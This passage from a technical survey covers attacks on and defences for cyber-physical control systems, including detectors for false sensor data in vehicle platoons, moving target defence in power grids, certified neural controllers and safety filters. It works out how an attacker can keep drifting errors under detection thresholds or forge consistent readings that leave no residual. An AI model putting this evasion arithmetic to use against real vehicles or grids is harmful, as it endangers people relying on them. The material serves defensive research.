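where S is the running total, r_k is the size of the latest residual and δ is an allowance for normal errors. The alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold, and the total then restarts from zero. In the car it is better to keep the sign of the residual, so that random errors cancel out, and to run a second total for errors in the other direction.

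With δ = 0.01 m, the drift adds 0.01 m to the total at each reading, so the total passes 0.3 m after just over three seconds, when the gap error is about 0.6 m. Adding up the residuals is equivalent to comparing the current gap reading with a gap calculated from the starting point and all the speeds reported since. Random errors in the gap readings mostly cancel in that comparison, but a steady drift does not.

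The allowance is needed because sensors also have small steady errors. A speed reading that is always wrong by 0.05 m/s adds 0.005 m to every residual. Without the allowance, this error would trigger the alarm after six seconds.

An attacker who knows the allowance can avoid triggering the alarm by increasing the gap error by 0.01 m per reading. The error then reaches 2 m in 20 seconds, or about 17 if the attacker begins with a jump of just under 0.3 m. With only the single-reading test, it could reach 2 m in 0.7 seconds. The cumulative test therefore makes the fastest undetected attack more than twenty times slower, but does not stop it. If the drift continued, a controller holding the reported gap at 20 m would reduce the real gap to zero in a little over three minutes.

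*Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) analyses this kind of attacker, who has perfect knowledge of the plant and the detector. Holding the residual just at the threshold does the most damage, but residuals held there no longer look random. A randomness test therefore forces the attacker to balance them with residuals of the opposite sign. *Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks* (2020) explains that the attacker doesn't have to avoid alarms entirely, only keep them from becoming more frequent than usual.

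### Attacks that leave no residual

The drift left a residual because the attacker falsified only the gap. If the attacker also makes the closing speed look 0.2 m/s lower than it is, the two false readings agree, as in the earlier attack on both gap and speed. The residuals and their total are then zero apart from noise, so lowering the threshold or adding up more readings cannot help.

Only an independent source can expose this attack. For instance, the car ahead could broadcast its speed, and the follower could subtract its own wheel speed to get a second value for the closing speed. A disagreement of 0.2 m/s in a single reading proves little, but it also accumulates over time. With an allowance of 0.1 m/s and an alarm threshold of 0.5 m, the cumulative test would trigger an alarm after five seconds, when the gap error is 1 m.

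A source is independent only if the attacker cannot falsify it along with the others. Two readings from the same hijacked radar are not independent, and a radio message gives the attacker another channel to attack. As with the current meters, the alarm doesn't show which source is false.

### Four cars and a recurrent network

In 2022, Guoxin Sun, Tansu Alpcan, Benjamin Rubinstein and Seyit Camtepe combined a trained detector with a check that compares sources. *Cyber-Physical System Security and Adversarial Machine Learning* (Alpcan, 2022) describes the design and results. Four simulated BMW X5s drove as a platoon on a highway, among motorcycles, cars, trucks and trailers whose drivers ranged from cooperative to competitive. Each car received messages from the car directly ahead and from the leader.

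The trained part was a recurrent network that took the distance and relative speed measured by the car's own sensors and predicted the acceleration the controller should command. The controller also used radio messages, which might be false, so a large difference between its command and the prediction raised an alarm.

The physical part consisted of a speed checker and a distance checker. Both used simple equations of motion to compare the sensor readings with the messages.

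The researchers tested three kinds of attack:

- Ordinary false data, added without regard to the physics.
- Model-aware false data, from an attacker who knows the equations of the system.
- Masked attacks, in which the attacker adds small changes to hide the false data from the network. The attacker has full knowledge of the network and finds the changes in repeated gradient steps, much as PGD does.

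Trained detectors handled ordinary false data well, and combining them with the physical check was only slightly better. Under masked attacks, the combination doubled the F1 score of three trained detectors used alone, which must therefore have scored about 0.5 or less, since F1 cannot exceed 1. The masking probably helped the physical check, because changes chosen to fool a network may make speeds and distances inconsistent.

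Model-aware false data defeated the physical check when the check was used alone. Adding an adversarially retrained network to the combination improved detection further. This makes sense because retraining prepares the network for attacks that the equations of motion cannot expose.

The study also measured how the cars moved during attacks, which many detector studies do not. With the combined defence, the distance between cars hardly fluctuated during an attack and stayed larger than with any of the other detectors. The study tested a detector that protects a controller, so its results do not show how well a controller trained to withstand attacks would perform.

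An earlier paper by the same team, *Strategic Mitigation Against Wireless Attacks on Autonomous Platoons* (Sun, Alpcan and colleagues, 2021), models the decision of when to change control modes as a game. The attacker chooses whether to attack, the detector reports whether it has detected an attack, and the defender chooses between cooperative and ordinary cruise control. The defender follows the game's equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. This strategy allows for the detector's mistakes, whereas a defender using a fixed rule would act on every alarm. In a simulated attack on the link between the second and third cars, the method avoided a collision.

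### Physics Joins AI: checking messages between cars

A more recent system scores each message by how plausible it is. Ghiro, Pezzoni and colleagues (2026), in *Physics joins AI*, combine a neural network with rules that predict a car's next message from its previous one. If p, v and a are the position, speed and acceleration in the previous message and Δt is the time since then, the predictions are

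speed = v + a·Δt

position = p + v·Δt + ½a·Δt²

Each quantity has two limits. A message gets no penalty for a value below the lower limit and a penalty of 1 for a value above the upper limit, and the penalty rises steadily in between. The rules classify a message as false when its penalties add up to at least 1, so several slightly odd values can have the same effect as one impossible value.

| Quantity | No penalty up to | Full penalty from |
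|---|---|---|
| Rate of change of acceleration | 8 m/s³ | 20 m/s³ |
| Speed error | 10% of predicted speed | 25% |
| Position error | 20% of expected distance travelled | 30% |
| Sender's claimed distance from receiver | 200 m | 220 m |

The last rule uses an independent source, the radio signal, and flags a message if its claimed position is too far away for the signal to reach the receiver. A moving car that claims to have stopped can send messages that satisfy every equation of motion, because they look like a parked car's. But as the platoon drives on, the claimed position falls behind until it is out of radio range. This rule is crude, and Ghiro and colleagues would prefer to check the signal's actual strength, which their dataset does not contain.

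The network takes the last five messages as input. To measure the network's confidence, the system runs it ten times, each time switching off a random 10% of the units in certain layers, and checks how well the outputs agree. The rules also produce a confidence score, and when the two classifications differ, the system uses the one with the higher confidence. For example, if the rules classify a message as false with confidence 0.6 and the network classifies it as genuine with confidence 0.9, the system accepts the message.

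#### Detection scores

The researchers trained and tested the system on VeReMi, a collection of messages from simulated traffic in Luxembourg. They used eight kinds of false message, including frozen positions, random speeds and replays of another car's data.

| Detector | Genuine messages flagged | False messages caught | Replays of one chosen neighbour caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 9.5% | 86.4% of all kinds together | Not reported separately |
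| Network | 1.0% | 99.6–100% for the other seven kinds | 93.7% |
| Both | 0.0% | 99.7–100% for the other seven kinds | 93.8% |

The network alone caught almost as many false messages as the combined system, although Ghiro and colleagues conclude that the combination is significantly better than either part. The network's scores in the paper look worse because they also include errors in identifying the kind of attack, such as mistaking a frozen position for a false stop. The combined system does not have to tell these kinds apart.

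The main benefit was fewer false alarms. At ten messages a second, a 1% error rate would mean a false alarm about every ten seconds for each nearby car, which is too many for a system that breaks up the platoon in response. The rules helped reduce false alarms even though they made more mistakes than the network, presumably because they accepted with high confidence many of the genuine messages that the network wrongly flagged.

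#### Collisions and fallback

The researchers then ran each experiment 100 times in a highway simulator the system had not been trained on. A platoon of four cars travelled at about 100 km/h while the leader repeatedly sped up and slowed down. The frozen-position, random-position and false-stop attacks caused a collision in every run without the defence and in no run with it.

Among the other attacks, false speeds and shifted positions never caused a collision, even without a defence. Replays caused some collisions, which the defence made much rarer but did not eliminate. In most cases the system detected an attack at the first false message, and the average reaction time was about 0.1 seconds.

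The fallback takes much longer than the detection. The cars are too close together to switch to ordinary cruise control immediately, so they first use radar to widen the gaps from about 15 m to 35 m, which took 23 seconds in one run. The defence therefore depends on the radar staying reliable while the gaps widen.

The attacks were fixed in advance, and none was a slow drift. At 100 km/h a car travels 2.8 m between messages, so the rules do not penalise a position error of up to 0.56 m. An attacker could add 0.5 m to the error with every message and reach 5 m in one second without any penalty for position. The network might detect an error that grows this fast, but the smaller drift in the car-following example would be much harder to detect from half a second of messages. A cumulative test would be a natural addition for detecting slow drift.

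### Changing the grid under the attacker

The checks described so far rely on the physics staying the same, which gives an attacker time to learn it. Moving target defence regularly changes the system so that the attacker's knowledge goes out of date. Zografopoulos and colleagues consider it most attractive against slow, stealthy attacks that get past detection thresholds.

Power grid operators can change the reactance of some transmission lines, the property that mainly determines how power divides between parallel routes. The devices that do this, called D-FACTS, already exist for steering power flows. Changing a reactance changes the matrix H, which links the grid's state to its readings, so an attack built from the old H leaves a residual.

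Suppose two parallel lines carry 135 MW and 90 MW. The flow on the first must be 1.5 times the flow on the second, so an attacker can add 30 MW and 20 MW to the readings without leaving a residual. The operator then raises the first line's reactance by 20%. The ratio falls to 1.25 and the true flows become 125 MW and 100 MW. If the attacker adds the same errors as before, the readings are 155 MW and 120 MW. But the first reading should be 150 MW when the second is 120 MW, so the readings are inconsistent by 5 MW.

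The change also moves 10 MW from one line to the other. If the second line is near its limit, the operator may have to use a more expensive generator elsewhere. Larger changes expose more attacks but tend to cost more.

#### A pool of detectors that vote

The defender can also change the trained detector. In *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids*, Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor (2025) study an attacker whose false data both satisfies the grid's equations and fools a neural network. A platoon's attacker might try this combination of model-aware and masked attacks too.

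One defence makes ten copies of a trained detector. It changes each copy's weights at random by up to 10%, then retrains each copy on false data of a different size. Some copies also get adversarial training. The ten detectors vote, and the operator replaces them all when the line reactances change.

Voting works if the detectors have different weaknesses. If an attack has a 20% chance of fooling each detector independently, it has a 0.6% chance of fooling six or more of the ten. If all the detectors share the same weakness, the vote adds nothing. The random changes and varied training are meant to keep the detectors' weaknesses different.

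The table shows the results for a simulated grid with 14 buses.

| Defence | Attacks caught | Rise in generation cost | Time to prepare detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten detectors, six with adversarial training | 94.2% | None | 3,832 s |
| Large reactance changes alone | Over 99% | 1.6% | None |
| Slightly smaller changes and ten detectors, none with adversarial training | Over 99% | 0.96% | 1,092 s |
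| Much smaller changes and ten detectors, one with adversarial training | Over 99% | 0.1% | 1,551 s |

The cost percentages measure the increase in the minimum generation cost of meeting demand within the grid's limits, compared with the cost when reactances are at their cheapest settings. For every €100,000 spent on generation, the large changes alone would add €1,600, the combination without adversarial training would add €960, and the combination with one adversarially trained detector would add €100. These figures exclude device wear and computing costs.

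Adversarial training is thus most valuable here because it lets operators disturb the grid less. With one adversarially trained detector, reactance changes could be much smaller with no apparent loss of detection, whereas changes that small caught only 9% of attacks on their own. Preparing the detectors takes less than half an hour, and Chen and colleagues suggest doing it in the hours between reactance changes.

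#### What the attacker still knows

Chen and colleagues also report that detectors with ordinary adversarial training caught none of the attacks by an adaptive attacker. This comparison favours the moving defence because its attacker knew less. The attacker of the fixed detectors knew their current settings and could keep searching until an attack succeeded, while the attacker of the moving defence knew the original detector and the old reactances but not the new ones. The method is designed to keep the attacker's knowledge out of date, and the 99% figure applies only while the defender manages to do that.

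How often a moving target defence needs to change the system depends on how fast the attacker can learn. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that changes every few hours are enough. A predictable series of changes would be weaker, because an attacker could learn the pattern. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion*, write that most existing methods choose one best plan for each operating condition, so similar conditions lead to similar plans.

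Their alternative is a generative model that proposes many different plans. It chooses which lines to change, then how much to change each one, and then adjusts the changes together. Training favours plans with a high value of D − λC, where D is the average residual that an outdated attack would leave, C is the added generation cost and λ weights that cost. In simulations with 118 and 300 buses, the model produced plans about ten times faster than conventional optimisation. Operators can also choose another plan when some devices are in use for their normal functions.

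#### Shuffling the sensors instead

Shuffling sensor labels does not disturb the power flow. In *ROAM* (Haider, Mali and colleagues, 2026), a device that collects grid measurements shuffles the labels of some sensors before sending the data on. The control centre can undo the shuffle, but an attacker on the link cannot easily tell which reading belongs to which sensor. An error the attacker meant for one sensor therefore lands on another, where it is more likely to make the readings violate the physical equations.

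A controller trained by reinforcement learning decides every three seconds how many sensors to shuffle and which ones. It also chooses whether the control centre will restore the labels by using a shared secret number, called a seed, or by matching the shuffled readings to predicted values. Matching is slower but still works if an attacker steals the seed.

Haider and colleagues tested ROAM against a second learning agent that could observe the defender's most recent configuration and adapt its attacks. ROAM still detected more than 92% of attacks, and fewer than 2.6% remained stealthy. This attacker is harder to defend against than one with old information, but it could not recover the complete shuffle in time to use it. The seed for the shuffle must also stay secret. If it is stolen when only a few sensors are shuffled, more attacks could go undetected than with no shuffling, because undoing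 the shuffle wrongly can put the false data back where the attacker wanted it.

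## Proofs and safety filters for adversarially trained controllers

A controller that passes every test can still fail in an untested situation. Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Learning of Robust and Safe Controllers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, trained a cart-pole controller against a network that varied the friction and moved the target. The trained controller stayed within its safety limits from all 1,000 random starting states. But 1,000 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%, and an attacker would look for those failures. Bortolussi and colleagues therefore say that their controller has no worst-case guarantee.

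If engineers know the plant's equations of motion, a proof can cover every state in a region, including states that no test has reached. Adversarial training can then help find a controller for which such a proof exists.

### Stored energy

A Lyapunov function V assigns each state a number that behaves like stored energy. It is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. For example, if a car's controller halves the spacing error e at each step, V = e² falls to a quarter of its previous value.

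The system cannot leave the region where V is below a chosen level, because leaving would require V to rise. V is then a certificate for that region, and a larger certified region is more useful.

Disturbances can push V up. Suppose wind or a slope adds d to the spacing error, so that the next error is 0.5e + d. A little algebra gives

next V ≤ 0.5V + 2d²

If d never exceeds 0.1 m, the last term is at most 0.02. Once V is 0.04 or less, it stays there, because 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.04. The spacing error then never exceeds 0.2 m, whatever the pattern of disturbances. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that if V loses at least a fraction κ of its value at each step and the disturbance adds at most v, V stays at or below v/κ once it is there.

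Subtracting V = e² from both sides of the inequality gives

next V − V ≤ 2d² − 0.5e²

The right-hand side is the supply rate, the energy that the disturbance supplies minus what the system must lose. A system is dissipative if its stored energy never rises by more than this supply, and V is then called a storage function. Summing the inequality over many steps shows that the total squared error is at most four times the total squared disturbance, plus a term for the starting state. A storage function can therefore be used to bound a disturbance's effect on performance, as well as to prove that the system stays within a region.

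### Training a controller together with its proof

Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, train a controller and its storage function together. The controller must balance a simulated pendulum upright using a motor barely strong enough to hold it horizontal. It is a small recurrent network that reads the pendulum's angle and angular velocity and keeps two numbers in memory.

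The storage function is a quadratic function of the state multiplied by a trained factor, which the design keeps positive. It is therefore zero at the target and positive elsewhere, whatever the network learns. Two conditions remain:

- From every state in the region, the next state is also in the region.
- The stored energy never rises by more than the disturbance supplies.

Training looks for violations of these conditions:

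1. Start with a controller and a quadratic storage function from an older design method.
2. Draw random states and disturbances from a box, and penalise any violation.
3. Use PGD to search the box for the worst violations, store them and train on them too.
4. Penalise high stored energy at a set of states in and just beyond the original region, which encourages the region to grow.
5. When PGD has found no violation for several rounds, simulate runs from a larger box and extend the training box to cover those that return to upright.
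6. Stop when the box no longer grows.

Step 3 matters because random sampling can miss violations that occupy very thin regions of the box. This approach is called counterexample-guided training. PGD here produces actual states and disturbances that violate a physical inequality, whereas in the voltage study it produced false readings that misled the controller.

### Checking every state

PGD can miss violations, so Junnarkar and colleagues finish with α,β-CROWN, a verifier that uses branch and bound.

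For example, suppose a verifier must prove that x² − 0.5x + 0.1 is positive for every x between 0 and 1. The curve x² is never below its tangent at the midpoint, x − 0.25. Replacing x² with this tangent gives a lower bound of 0.5x − 0.15, which is negative at x = 0, so the attempt is inconclusive. The verifier then splits the range in half and uses a new tangent at the midpoint of each half. This gives a lower bound of 0.0375 in both halves, which proves the claim.

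α,β-CROWN does the same with the controller, the storage function and the equations of motion combined. It puts straight-line bounds around each nonlinear part, such as the sine of the pendulum's angle, and splits the box wherever the bounds are too loose. According to Li, Zhong and colleagues, a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once. The result is "verified", "falsified" or, if time runs out, "unknown".

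Junnarkar and colleagues try different energy levels to find the largest region they can certify. They first run a quick PGD search for a counterexample at each level, and send the level to the verifier only if the search finds none. The check leaves out a tiny neighbourhood of the undisturbed upright position, because at that position the stored energy and the supply are both zero and a strict inequality cannot hold.

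### Where the factor of 78 comes from

Junnarkar and colleagues tested the method on two versions of the pendulum. In one, an unknown outside torque of up to 0.075 newton metres, a tenth of the motor's limit, disturbs the pendulum. In the other, the motor's actual torque may differ from the commanded torque by up to 25%.

The comparison method uses linear matrix inequalities. It replaces each nonlinear part with a quadratic condition that other functions also satisfy, so it has to prove stability for many systems besides the actual one. The table gives the area of the certified region, in radians times radians per second, and the total computing time.

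| Method | Outside torque | Motor error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix inequalities | 0.16 | 0.80 | 2 seconds each |
| Branch and bound, no training | 8.2 | 6.0 | 9 and 21 minutes |
| Storage function trained | 10.8 | 7.1 | 36 and 106 minutes |
| Controller and storage function trained | 12.5 | 8.1 | 32 and 115 minutes |

With an outside torque, the final region was 78 times larger than the one found with matrix inequalities. Most of this gain came from the verifier, which certified a region 51 times larger for the original controller and storage function. Training then enlarged the region by another 52%. With motor error, the final region was 10 times larger, of which training contributed 35%. Training both the controller and the storage function made the region only 14% to 16% larger than training the storage function alone.

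After training with an outside torque, PGD found no violation in a region of size 13.1, about 5% larger than the one the verifier could certify, so PGD alone would have come close to the right answer. However, the problem was small, with two state variables for the pendulum and two for the controller's memory. Verification still took 26 minutes with an outside torque and 96 minutes with motor error.

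The performance guarantee is also loose. It bounds the pendulum's typical deviation at 100 times the disturbance, or 7.5 for the largest allowed steady push, in mixed units of radians and radians per second. A pendulum hanging straight down is only 3.1 radians from upright. The guarantee that the pendulum stays in the certified region is much more informative about safety.

### What the proof assumes

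The outside torque and the motor error may follow any pattern, as long as they stay within their limits at every step. The theory allows for both at once, but each example includes only one. The rest of the model, including the pendulum's mass, length and friction, must be exact. The proof applies to a simulation with steps of 0.01 seconds.

The proof does not cover falsified sensor readings. In both examples, the controller receives the true angle and angular velocity.

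The same theory could cover false readings if their error had a known limit. Suppose the car's controller corrects half the spacing error it measures. If the true spacing error is e and the reading is wrong by m, the next spacing error is e − 0.5(e + m) = 0.5e − 0.5m. The reading error therefore acts like a disturbance half its size, so a proof for disturbances of up to 0.1 metres would cover reading errors of up to 0.2 metres.

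The pendulum proof is harder to extend because a false reading would also enter the controller's memory and affect later commands, even if it changed the torque by less than 0.075 newton metres. Junnarkar and colleagues would have to include reading errors in the equations and run the verification again. The limit must apply to the total error in a reading, not just to the change in error since the previous reading.

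### An adversary that imitates a poor simulator

Earlier work used an adversary to prepare controllers for errors in the simulator. In *Adversarially Robust Neural Lyapunov Control*, Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2024) alternated between training a controller together with a neural Lyapunov function and training an adversary that altered the simulated machine. The adversary used reinforcement learning to learn how to keep the machine away from its target by changing properties such as mass, length, friction or gravity within set ranges. When the equations of motion were unknown, they first trained a model of the machine and let the adversary add errors to the model's predictions.

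The controller's loss measured violations of the Lyapunov conditions under these changes. The training procedure searched for states that broke the conditions and added them to the training set, as in the later pendulum study.

Wei and colleagues tested the method on a pendulum, a two-link pendulum, a cart-pole and a car following a circular path. Their controller reached the target state in every test, faster than the alternatives. With known equations, the same approach without an adversary failed on the two-link pendulum, and on the car when the learned adversary chose the changes. Training with random changes helped on the pendulum and the cart-pole but made some other results worse. RARL, the force-adversary method, failed on the two-link pendulum.

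The comparison under worst-case changes favours the new method because only its controller had trained against the adversary used in the test. Wei and colleagues also say their controller has a theoretical guarantee of stability, but that guarantee requires the Lyapunov conditions to hold at every state, and they report no final verification of this. Their controller, too, always received the true state.

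### How a safety filter works

A large or unfamiliar network may be too hard to verify. A safety filter avoids this problem by checking the network's actions one at a time. It predicts what a proposed action will do, tests whether the result is acceptable and, if not, replaces the action. Bortolussi and colleagues suggest adding such a filter, or shield, to their controller.

Many filters use a barrier function h, which is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary of the safe region. The filter lets h fall no faster than a rate proportional to its current value, so the system slows down as it approaches the boundary. The filter chooses the permitted action closest to the one the controller proposed, as *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) describes.

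Suppose a car must stay at least 5 m behind the one in front, so h is the gap minus 5 m. In this simplified example, the controller chooses the closing speed directly, and the filter limits that speed to 0.5 × h per second. At a gap of 20 m, the car may close at up to 7.5 m/s. At 7 m, the limit is 1 m/s, so the filter would reduce a proposed 3 m/s to 1 m/s. A real controller sets the acceleration, and its barrier function must account for speed and braking distance.

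#### A shield without equations of motion

Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, built a shield for systems whose equations of motion and controller's inner workings are unknown. They first searched near ordinary simulated runs for states from which the controller would fail. They then trained a detector to recognise such states and a backup controller to take over and recover whenever it detects one.

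The table shows three of their tasks. The F-16 controller has to keep a simulated jet level and within its flight limits.

| Task | Failures found by random search | Failures found by directed search | Failures the shield prevented | Fewer unsafe states found with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 | 0.01% | 2.60% | 96.4% | 96.7% |
| Walking humanoid | 0.38% | 2.00% | 91.9% | 22.9% |
| Platoon of eight cars | 0.72% | 4.13% | 100% | 100% |

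The last two columns measure different things. For the humanoid, the shield prevented 92% of the failures from attacks on the original controller. But when Xiong and colleagues searched again with the shield in place, they found only 23% fewer unsafe states than before. A shield can therefore stop most attacks on the original controller and still leave the system vulnerable to many new ones.

Xiong and colleagues say that their shield has no verifiable guarantee. No action can restore safety from some states, and the detector was trained only on attacks found earlier. The attacks physically disturbed the aircraft or robot, as turbulence or a bump in the ground might, and the detector always received the true state. The results therefore do not show how well the shield handles false data injection.

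#### A learned Lyapunov function as the filter

*Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems* (Cirrincione and Fagiolini, 2026) describes a filter that uses equations of motion. A classical adaptive controller moves a simulated two-joint robot arm along a set path, and a trained network adds a correction to the torques. The filter passes only torques that make a learned Lyapunov function V fall at a set rate or faster.

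For a robot arm, each extra unit of torque changes the rate at which V rises by a fixed amount, b, in any given state. With one joint, the filter can therefore find the nearest permitted torque in a single step:

new torque = proposed torque − max(0, b × proposed torque − c) / b

Here c is the most the torque may add to the rate. If b is 2 and c is 3, the network's proposed torque of 4 would add 8, so the filter lowers it to 1.5, which adds 3.

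The formula becomes unreliable when b is close to zero. If b is 0.01, an excess of 0.05 changes the torque by 5. If b is zero, the torque has no effect on V, and the filter works only if V is already falling fast enough.

Cirrincione and Fagiolini trained V on a mixture of states the arm had visited, random states and states that PGD found to violate the decrease condition. With a load of 0.4 kg, the complete system reduced tracking error by 41% at normal friction and by 24% at five times that friction, compared with the classical controller alone. With a hand-derived Lyapunov function in place of V, the reductions were 5% and 18%.

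The gains held only over a narrow range of loads. In a sweep of eight loads at both friction levels, the new system beat the classical controller in three of 16 cases. With no load and normal friction, its error was 22 radians, against 0.5 for the classical controller. Cirrincione and Fagiolini attribute this failure to the formula's behaviour when b is small, which the trained network made worse.

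The stability proof requires a margin for errors in the filter's model of the arm. The margin must be at least the largest model error times the steepest slope of V. With Cirrincione and Fagiolini's cautious estimate of 600 for that slope, the margin of 0.5 that they tested covers a model error of less than 0.001. Even this margin made tracking worse than with the classical controller. The best results came from a filter with no margin, and the proof applies to that filter only if the model is exact. The researchers also leave verifying a full region to future work.

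### When the filter sees a false state

Every filter that relies on a model needs the current state as input, so false readings can make it approve a dangerous action. In the car example, suppose an attacker makes a gap of 7 m look like 17 m. The filter now allows a closing speed of 6 m/s and approves the controller's 3 m/s, which is three times the safe limit for the true gap. *Stealthy Deactivation of Safety Filters* (2024) demonstrates such attacks in simulation and proposes a detector for them.

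False readings can also make the filter block a safe action. If a gap of 20 m looks like 6 m, the filter limits the closing speed to 0.5 m/s, although 7.5 m/s would be safe. This delays the car, but a filter that blocks an evasive manoeuvre could cause an accident.

#### Error bounds and margins

One response is to assume a known limit on the error in the estimated state. If the gap reading can be wrong by at most 1 m, the filter subtracts 1 m before calculating h. A gap of 7 m that is measured as 8 m then gives the correct limit of 1 m/s. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) proves more generally that the true state stays safe if the filter keeps the estimated state inside a suitably reduced set. In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021), Cosner, Singletary and colleagues demonstrated a related method on a Segway that estimated its state with an onboard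 stereo camera.

Another approach is to make the safety condition stricter. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) adds a robustness term to the condition and proves that the system stays safe when the state estimate is slightly wrong. Larger terms give stronger guarantees, but very large ones make the control action swing sharply when the state changes slightly. This could help an attacker, because small false readings would have larger effects.

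Both replies assume a bound on measurement error, which an attacker may exceed. Engineers can estimate a camera's ordinary error from tests, but an attacker who takes over the camera can report anything. Even with the 1 m allowance, reporting a 7 m gap as 17 m gives a speed limit of 5.5 m/s. Alarms on measurements can rule out some large errors, but not a slow drift that leaves no residual.

#### Several sensors, some of them false

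A safety filter with redundant sensors can tolerate false readings of any size, provided that enough sensors remain uncompromised. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) combines a barrier-function filter with a method that reconstructs the state from partly falsified sensor data, and proves safety for general nonlinear systems. *Secure Safety Filter* (2025) reports that, in tests, a related design for flight control kept a drone out of unsafe regions while one of the drone's two sensor units was under attack.

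When two sensor readings conflict, a filter can sometimes keep the system safe without identifying the false one. If one radar gives a gap of 7 m and another gives 17 m, the filter can allow only closing speeds that are safe at both distances, which here means a limit of 1 m/s.

An attacker can still use this caution to block safe actions. If the false radar reading is 5.5 m, the car is limited to closing at 0.25 m/s, however large the true gap is. The two readings may also require opposite actions, for example if one shows an obstacle just ahead and the other a car about to hit from behind. There may then be no action that is safe under both.

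## What robustness costs in accuracy, response and false alarms

A car that acts on the more alarming of two radar readings will often drive more slowly than it needs to. Other defences have drawbacks too, and operators face them every day, even though attacks are rare.

### Why accuracy and robustness can conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that for some tasks no model can be both highly accurate and robust. Their proof uses an artificial classification task, which we can picture as a detector deciding whether a valve is open (+1) or closed (−1). One sensor reports the correct value 95% of the time. A hundred weaker sensors each report 0.3 times the correct value plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, so each has the correct sign about 62% of the time.

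Averaging the weak sensors reduces the noise to 0.1. The average has the correct sign 99.9% of the time, so a detector trained only for accuracy will rely on it. But an attacker who can change every reading by 0.6 can turn each 0.3 into −0.3, and the average then almost always has the wrong sign. The same attack only lowers the good sensor's reading from 1 to 0.4, so a detector that uses this sensor alone is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack.

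If the good sensor is right 95% of the time, a classifier with an error rate of δ in ordinary cases can have an accuracy of at most 19δ under attack. A classifier that is 99% accurate in ordinary cases can therefore be at most 19% accurate under attack, and one that is 96% accurate can be at most 76% accurate. More training data cannot raise these limits, because they come from the sensors.

A year later, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's error under attack into two parts:

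robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the share of ordinary inputs that the model gets wrong. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but an attacker could push across the boundary into another class. The TRADES training method has a separate term for each error. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, raising the weight of the boundary term from 0.1 to 5 increased accuracy under attack from 27% to 51% and lowered ordinary accuracy from 91% to 82%. On handwritten digits, an easier task, the same change lowered ordinary accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point.

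*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) traces the conflict between robustness and accuracy to shortcuts, which are correlations that hold only under the training conditions. A model that stops using them loses some ordinary accuracy, but features that cause the outcome remain useful when conditions change. If the valve had an accurate sensor that was hard to falsify, the detector would not have to trade accuracy for robustness. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) adds that when a disturbance changes more than half of a model's answers, training the model to be more accurate makes it do worse under that disturbance.

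Adversarial training can improve ordinary accuracy when training data are scarce. Tsipras and colleagues saw this with small samples of images, but the benefit shrank and then reversed as they added data. The review *Implementing Responsible AI* (2023) reports the same pattern. The effect may help explain why the hardened voltage controller did slightly better than the ordinary one on days without attacks.

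### The same conflict in a control loop

These proofs concern classifiers, but a simple controller faces a similar choice. Suppose it tries to hold a machine at position zero with the rule

next position = position − k × reading

where the gain k sets how strongly it reacts. Without an attack, the reading equals the position.

| | k = 0.5 | k = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| One false reading of 1 m moves the machine by | 0.5 m | 0.2 m |
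| After five steps, a real disturbance of 1 m has shrunk to | 0.03 m | 0.33 m |
| A constant false bias of 1 m eventually moves the machine by | 1 m | 1 m |

Adversarial training penalises sensitivity, so it would tend to favour the lower gain. But one false reading causes position errors that total 1 m over all later steps at either gain.

Lowering the gain does not protect against a constant bias, because the machine still comes to rest only when the reading is zero. With a bias of 1 m, it stops 1 m from its target, and a lower gain only makes it take longer to get there.

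A physical consistency check is another way to deal with large false readings. Suppose the machine normally moves no more than 0.3 m between readings, apart from the controller's own corrections. The check can reject a sudden jump of 1 m, so the engineer can keep the faster gain of 0.5. But the check also rejects the true reading after a collision knocks the machine 1 m sideways.

One compromise is to reject the first such reading but accept a second that confirms it. The correction then starts one step late and leaves an error of 0.06 m after five steps, still much less than 0.33 m. However, falsifying two readings in a row gets past this check, as does a constant bias of less than 0.3 m.

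### Hardened robots that failed at ordinary tasks

In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) measured the performance lost to adversarial training on a real robot that follows a person at a distance of about a metre. One neural network detects hand gestures in camera images that switch the following on or off. Another uses 541 distance readings from a lidar (laser scanner) to choose one of seven movements.

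The researchers distinguish three kinds of error:

- A transient error affects an isolated input, while the network handles similar inputs correctly.
- A conditional error affects one region of inputs, such as scans with an obstacle nearby.
- A systematic error affects all inputs.

For the lidar network, they used a generalisation of adversarial training called safety-domain training. The engineer defines sets of inputs, called safety domains, and the outputs allowed for each. The training loss is then

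average error on the data + λ × average worst-case error in the safety domains

Ordinary adversarial training is the special case in which each domain is a small neighbourhood around one training example. In this study, the domains contained scans with an object less than 20 cm in front of the robot, and the network had to avoid every forward movement. Training used a calculated upper limit on the error instead of a gradient search, so the trained network satisfies the rule for every scan in the domains.

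| Scans in which the robot must not move forward | Accuracy on held-back scans | Test scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
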